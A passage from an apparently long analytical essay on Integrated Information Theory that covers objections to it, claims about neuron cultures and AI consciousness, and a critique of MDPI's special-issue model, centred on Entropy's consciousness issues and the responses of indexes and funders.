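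The two sides agree on the facts about these circuits, but each needs a further assumption to reach its conclusion. Hanson and Walker must assume that consciousness belongs to the computation, so that experience can't differ unless the pattern of states does. Defenders of IIT must assume that a real difference in wiring can be a difference in experience even if it never shows in behaviour. Hanson and Walker recognise this second view as a genuine alternative but think it can only be accepted as an axiom, which is also true of their own view.

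### The unfolding argument

Adrien Doerig and colleagues had already made a broader case in 2019, in a different journal. Their unfolding argument replaces a network that has loops with a chain of layers, one for each time step, so that signals only move forward. For any task of limited length, the chain gives the same outputs as the original network, though it generally needs many more units.

Those outputs include everything a subject might report about an experience. If the original reports seeing red, so does the chain, although only the original is conscious according to IIT. Experiments on consciousness rely on such reports, so Doerig and colleagues argue that no experiment could show that IIT is right about this difference.

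The main reply is that researchers can test the theory on people instead of on the chain. Albantakis (2025) writes in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* that theories of consciousness can only be validated through our own experience, in healthy adults who can report it. Marshall and colleagues would then apply a theory that has passed such tests to animals and machines, with as much confidence as the human evidence justifies.

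Testing IIT on humans and then applying it to machines is reasonable, and researchers in other fields also apply theories to cases they can't check directly. IIT's conclusions about machines are therefore only as secure as its evidence from humans, most of which comes from proxies for Φ.

### Neurons that play a video game

Moon's two calls both list artificial consciousness as a keyword, but IIT's developers published their detailed case about computers outside the special issues. Entropy published a claim that one artificial system, made of living cells, is probably conscious. *What Is It like to Be a Brain Organoid* (Montoya and Montoya, 2023) discusses DishBrain, a 2022 experiment by Brett Kagan and colleagues in which cultured human or mouse neurons played the video game Pong. Electrodes signaled the ball's position to the neurons, and the neurons' activity moved the paddle. Rallies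 lengthened with practice more than they did in controls without working neurons.

Montoya and Montoya assess the culture against four theories of consciousness. They find that it lacks the long-term memory and value systems that global neuronal workspace theory requires, the extensive feedback between brain areas that recurrent processing theory requires, and the self-awareness that higher-order theories require. They argue that only IIT allows it to be conscious.

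The paper doesn't calculate Φ. It says that a value "plainly different from 0 can be deduced from the firing rate" of the cells, and later calls that value high. This inference fails under IIT, because a chain of neurons with no loops can fire rapidly and still have a Φ of zero, while silent neurons can contribute to an experience. Learning doesn't establish the point either, since IIT separates what a system does from what it is.

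The paper's more modest claim, that IIT permits a culture like this to have some experience, is probably right. Neurons in a dish can form loops, and even two switches that copy each other score above zero on IIT's measure. But a score above zero is so easy to reach that it doesn't justify the paper's conclusion that scientists are creating "a new kind of sentient being".

### Checking AI against several theories

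In *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2026) derive indicators, features that a theory links to consciousness, from several theories and look for them in an AI system. The results raise or lower the probability that the system is conscious. One indicator, from global workspace theory, is a broadcasting mechanism. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI*, it seems possible to build such features into conventional systems. Ryota Kanai, a guest editor of Entropy's newest issue on consciousness, co-wrote the 2026 indicators paper.

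The method comes from a 2023 report led by Butlin and Long, which took computational functionalism as its working hypothesis and left out IIT because the two conflict. *How to Tell Whether an AI Is Conscious* (Simon and Long, 2023) summarises the report for a general audience.

The two approaches can easily lead to different conclusions. Suppose a computer runs a spreadsheet, then an AI agent with a global workspace. The agent would be the stronger candidate for consciousness under the indicators, but the conclusion under IIT would be much the same for both, since the hardware hasn't changed. If someone moved the agent to a neuromorphic chip without altering its computations, the indicators would stay the same, but the conclusion under IIT might change.

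Leaving IIT out makes the indicator method practical, because researchers can inspect an AI's architecture but can't calculate Φ for the chips it runs on. However, the indicators don't account for the chance that functionalism is false. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-four chance that IIT is right that programs on conventional computers aren't conscious shouldn't put the probability that such a program is conscious above about three in four, however many indicators it has.

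## Does the criticism of MDPI's special issues apply to these?

Critics of MDPI object mainly to its business model. A publisher that charges authors for each paper earns more by publishing more papers. Special issues bring in papers cheaply, because guest editors usually work for free, invite people they know and help find referees. In return, the editors get some prestige and a place to publish their own work. *The Issue with Special Issues* (Crosetto, Gómez Barreiro and Hanson, 2026) adds that publishers would struggle to reject a guest editor's own manuscript, because they might lose the editor's free labour and the papers the editor's contacts would have sent.

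Standards can slip under this system even if nobody is dishonest. Each guest editor gains a little by being lenient, but leniency harms everyone who relies on the journal's reputation. The risk grows with the number of guest editors, and some publishers recruit them through mass emails.

### Faster acceptance and fewer rejections

*The strain on scientific publishing* (Hanson, Gómez Barreiro and colleagues, 2024) provides the main evidence on volume and speed. (Mark Hanson of the University of Exeter is not the Hanson who co-wrote the zombie paper.) The paper reports that the yearly number of articles in the two main citation indexes rose from about 1.92 million in 2016 to 2.82 million in 2022. MDPI accounted for roughly 27% of the increase, more than any other publisher. By 2022, according to Crosetto and colleagues, 88% of MDPI's papers were in special issues.

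In 2022, MDPI took an average of about 37 days to accept a submitted paper. Frontiers, which also relies on special issues, took 72 days, and some older publishers took more than 130. MDPI's times had also become more uniform, which is odd because some papers may need only a few reworded sentences while others need a new experiment. Its rejection rates fell over the same period, and they were lower at the MDPI journals that published a larger share of their papers in special issues.

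These figures don't measure the quality of referees' reports. Publishers also define rejection differently, so Hanson and colleagues trust the trends more than the raw rates. Lighter review would explain both the speed and why MDPI rejects fewer papers than it used to, while an efficient office could explain only the speed.

Entropy's advertised 22 days can't be compared with the 37, because it is the time to a first decision, which includes rejections. The dates in Moon's two issues allow a rough check. At least six papers were published after the calls had closed. If they were submitted by the deadline, the quickest took at least 38 days from submission to publication, and the slowest, Leung and Tsuchiya's study of fly brains, took at least 165. These six are a poor guide to the average because they were published late, and the editors may have accepted some manuscripts after the deadline.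 But some papers in these issues do seem to have taken much longer than five weeks.

### Guest editors who publish their own papers

Crosetto, Gómez Barreiro and Hanson also worked on the 2024 study, so much of the statistical case against MDPI comes from one team. For the 2026 paper they collected 110,912 special issues that five publishers ran between 2015 and 2025, and matched guest editors' names against the bylines of every paper except editorials.

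On average, guest editors had co-written about one in seven of the papers in their own issues. In most issues, the share was no more than a third. Pesquisa FAPESP (2026), a Brazilian science magazine, reports that guest editors had co-written none of the papers in about 42,600 of the issues and up to a third of the papers in another 54,000.

Crosetto and colleagues treat anything above a third as misconduct. Among journals with at least one such issue, 14% of MDPI's special issues exceeded that threshold, compared with 9% at Frontiers, 5% at the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions* and 24% at BMC. MDPI's rate is lower than BMC's, but it publishes so many special issues that it accounts for 87% of those above the threshold. The researchers admit that the threshold is debatable. Small issues can also easily exceed it by accident, since two papers out of five is 40%, and 27% of the issues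 had five papers or fewer.

The problem extends beyond newer publishers. In *'Special issue-ization' as a growth and revenue strategy*, Mills, Mertkan and Aliusta (2025) examine three journals owned by one of the five biggest commercial publishers and argue that these companies are reproducing the special-issue model.

MDPI replied on 28 January 2026 with a statement, *Clarifying Editorial Oversight and Safeguards in Special Issues* (2026). Its current rules are as follows:

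- Guest editors may publish in their own issue, but their papers should not exceed 25% of its peer-reviewed content.
- An independent member of the editorial board handles any paper by a guest editor, who takes no part in choosing referees or making the decision.
- Guest editors may not handle papers by their collaborators.
- Whoever approved the issue on the journal's behalf continues to supervise it.

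MDPI adds that an issue with only three papers can exceed the limit if a guest editor writes one of them, and that it doesn't believe "scale alone determines quality". It says special issues made up 62% of its output in 2024 and about 55% in 2025.

These rules are sensible and the point about small issues is fair, but enforcement is the weak point. An independent board member removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the publisher still has a reason to keep its guest editors happy. Crosetto and colleagues found that MDPI and other publishers remove the special-issue label from papers when an issue attracts too few of them, which makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a guest editor wrote any of them.

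### What indexes and funders did, and where Entropy stands

The 25% limit comes from the Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ), an index that many libraries and funders use to identify reputable journals. In late 2023 it threatened to remove journals whose special issues exceeded the limit. The share of papers by guest editors dropped sharply between 2023 and 2024, which Crosetto and colleagues take as a sign that such rules work. The timing is consistent with that, although the share had already been falling from a peak in 2020–21. *Entropy* appears to have stayed in the directory. TU Dresden's page on the journal, which shows ratings for 2023, lists it as indexed there.

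In early 2023 Clarivate, which runs the Web of Science index and calculates impact factors, removed MDPI's *International Journal of Environmental Research and Public Health* from the index. That journal is one of the two with the most special issues above the one-third line in Crosetto and colleagues' data. Entropy wasn't removed. It has been listed in Web of Science since 2009, according to its *Journal History*, and still has an impact factor, currently 2.0. MDPI has 330 journals in this year's citation reports, according to its blog post *5 Standout MDPI Journals from the 2025 Journal Citation Reports* (2026).

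An impact factor of 2.0 means that the journal's recent papers received about two citations each in a year. This is weak evidence of high standards, because impact factors count self-citations without limit, and Hanson and colleagues found that, among the publishers they compared, MDPI's journals cited themselves the most.

The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) went further and stopped paying for articles in special issues, whoever publishes them. Its regulations had always excluded these articles, but it had usually paid for them anyway. The number it funded rose from 33 in 2018 to 315 in 2022. The SNSF blamed special issues for encouraging a "publish or perish" culture and objected to journals that send mass invitations to potential guest editors. The rule applies to manuscripts submitted after 31 January 2024, and the SNSF's *Open access article publications* page still lists it.

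This affects only Entropy's recent consciousness issues. The calls for the first three had closed by the end of 2021. Moon's second issue stayed open for a year after the cut-off, and during that year the SNSF could have paid a Swiss-funded author's fee for an ordinary Entropy paper but not for the same paper in Moon's issue. From 2027 the SNSF will also refuse to pay any fee above 3,500 francs, but Entropy's current charge is well below that.

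Finland's decision was the harshest. Its Publication Forum (JUFO) is a national system in which panels of researchers rate journals, and the ratings affect how much money universities receive for their publications. In spring 2024 it asked researchers about poor reviewing and received 180 comments on 139 journals. The panels then downgraded 60 journals to level 0, the lowest rating, according to Publication Forum's *Changes to the level ratings of publication channels* (2024).

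The panels still had trouble with journals that met the formal criteria but might not review papers reliably. Publication Forum's *Grey area journals to level 0* (2024) explains that panels could now take the publisher's business model into account, and that MDPI and Frontiers journals would drop to level 0 unless a panel could recommend them "without reservation". In December the forum announced that it would downgrade 271 journals from the start of 2025. In *Finland vs. Germany* (2024), the psychologist Dorothy Bishop, who blogs as deevybee, counted 187 of them from MDPI.

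MDPI objected that downgrading so many journals at once suggested a general judgement rather than an assessment of each one. It has a point, since each journal had to earn an exception under the new policy. A level 0 rating under that policy is therefore weak evidence about any particular journal.

Entropy was probably among those downgraded. Only 16 MDPI journals stayed at level 1, according to Publication Forum's *Changes to the classification* (2024), which doesn't name them and no longer includes the list of journals that lost their rating. Publication Forum's *Results of Spring 2025 panel evaluations* (2025) lists MDPI's *Animals* and *Agronomy* among the journals that regained level 1, but not Entropy. The forum is also replacing the name "level 0" with "other identified publication channels" because people associated the old name with poor quality, although the category also includes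 sound journals that are merely new or local, according to the minutes in Publication Forum's *Panel meeting (3) 20.11.2025* (2025).

### Do the consciousness issues fit the pattern?

Judging by its long list of special issues, Entropy uses the high-volume model. But its consciousness issues look more like the older kind, which Crosetto and colleagues describe as marking a conference or gathering researchers around a single topic. "Models of Consciousness" grew out of an Oxford conference. Moon's two issues published 22 papers in about five years, which would bring in about 57,000 francs at today's charge, before discounts. The second had eight papers, fewer than the ten MDPI suggests as a minimum.

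Moon wrote none of the 22. On the measure that Crosetto and colleagues use, both issues score zero.

Albantakis and Tononi co-wrote at least one paper in the issue they edited, "Causal Composition", about systems with matching state transitions. One paper is within a 25% limit if the issue has four or more papers. One or both of them also co-wrote two other Entropy papers from 2019, "What Caused What?" and the study of visual space by Haun and Tononi. If those are also in the issue, it would need at least twelve papers to stay within the limit. The limit didn't exist at the time, so exceeding it wouldn't have broken the directory's rules. MDPI's present rule would send all three papers to an independent board member, but a statement from 2026 doesn't show who handled them in 2019.

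The 25% limit is based on who wrote the papers, so it doesn't cover a more important conflict of interest in this series. An editor who writes nothing for an issue can still choose papers that favour a theory the editor has spent years developing. Tononi, Northoff and Ruffini each helped to edit an issue built around their own work, and Northoff's call for papers describes the theory as "supported empirically by a wide range of evidence".

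The same people also appear as both authors and editors. Moon, Northoff and Zilio all wrote about IIT for Entropy before editing special issues, and Moon's first issue included work by Tononi and Albantakis. Some overlap is unavoidable in a field this small, but an overly friendly network would produce the same pattern. Readers can't tell which explanation is right from a list of authors and editors, though they could from the referees' reports if the journal published them.

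There is some evidence that IIT's supporters were not just publishing one another. Entropy published Hanson and Walker's zombie objection as well as "Causal Composition". Several papers in Moon's issues strongly criticize IIT. In one, Jon Mallatt complains that IIT's developers relied on long stretches of logical reasoning without checking them against hard evidence.

A conflict of interest is a reason to check a paper more carefully, but it doesn't make the paper wrong. "Causal Composition" rests on calculations that anyone with the right software can repeat, and their soundness doesn't depend on who edited the issue. The conflict matters more for the paper's interpretation, because a sympathetic editor might not press the authors on why a difference in wiring should be a difference in experience.

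Conversely, Montoya and Montoya's paper on neurons that play Pong, which draws a faulty inference about Φ, came out in an issue whose editor wrote none of the papers. In this series, a guest editor's name on a paper's author list is a poor guide to whether the paper is weak.

### How selective were the editors?

The choice of papers is a better test, and the issues differ on it. "Models of Consciousness" had written criteria, whereas Moon invited researchers from "all disciplines", and the resulting papers vary widely.

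The papers range from calculations and experiments, such as Leung and Tsuchiya's, to Chris Rourk's paper on ferritin, an iron-storage protein. Rourk proposes that electrons tunnel through layers of ferritin in certain neurons, and that this lets groups of neurons communicate and select which of them will fire. Rourk acknowledges that the hypothesis needs further testing, and argues that the mechanism would be consistent with IIT but can also be applied to other theories of consciousness. If it fits several rival theories, finding it in the brain would do little to support IIT over the others.

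Moon's second issue is just as mixed. Chris Percy and Andrés Gómez-Emilsson raise a precise problem for IIT 4.0 by asking what happens to a conscious self when the main complex moves from one part of a neural network to another. John Sanfey claims to prove by deduction that consciousness has causal power. Johnjoe McFadden compares IIT and global workspace theory with his own electromagnetic field theory and finds his own more successful, though the journal labels that paper an opinion. A simulation of meditation by Prakash Chandra Kavi and colleagues draws on global workspace theory and has little obvious connection to IIT.

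The rules for "Models of Consciousness" would probably have excluded Rourk and Sanfey, whose arguments don't centre on a formal model. They might also have excluded some of the most useful criticism in Moon's issues. Cea, Negro and Signorelli's paper is philosophy, not mathematics, and Darmon and colleagues' EEG study could have broken the rule against pure neuroscience.
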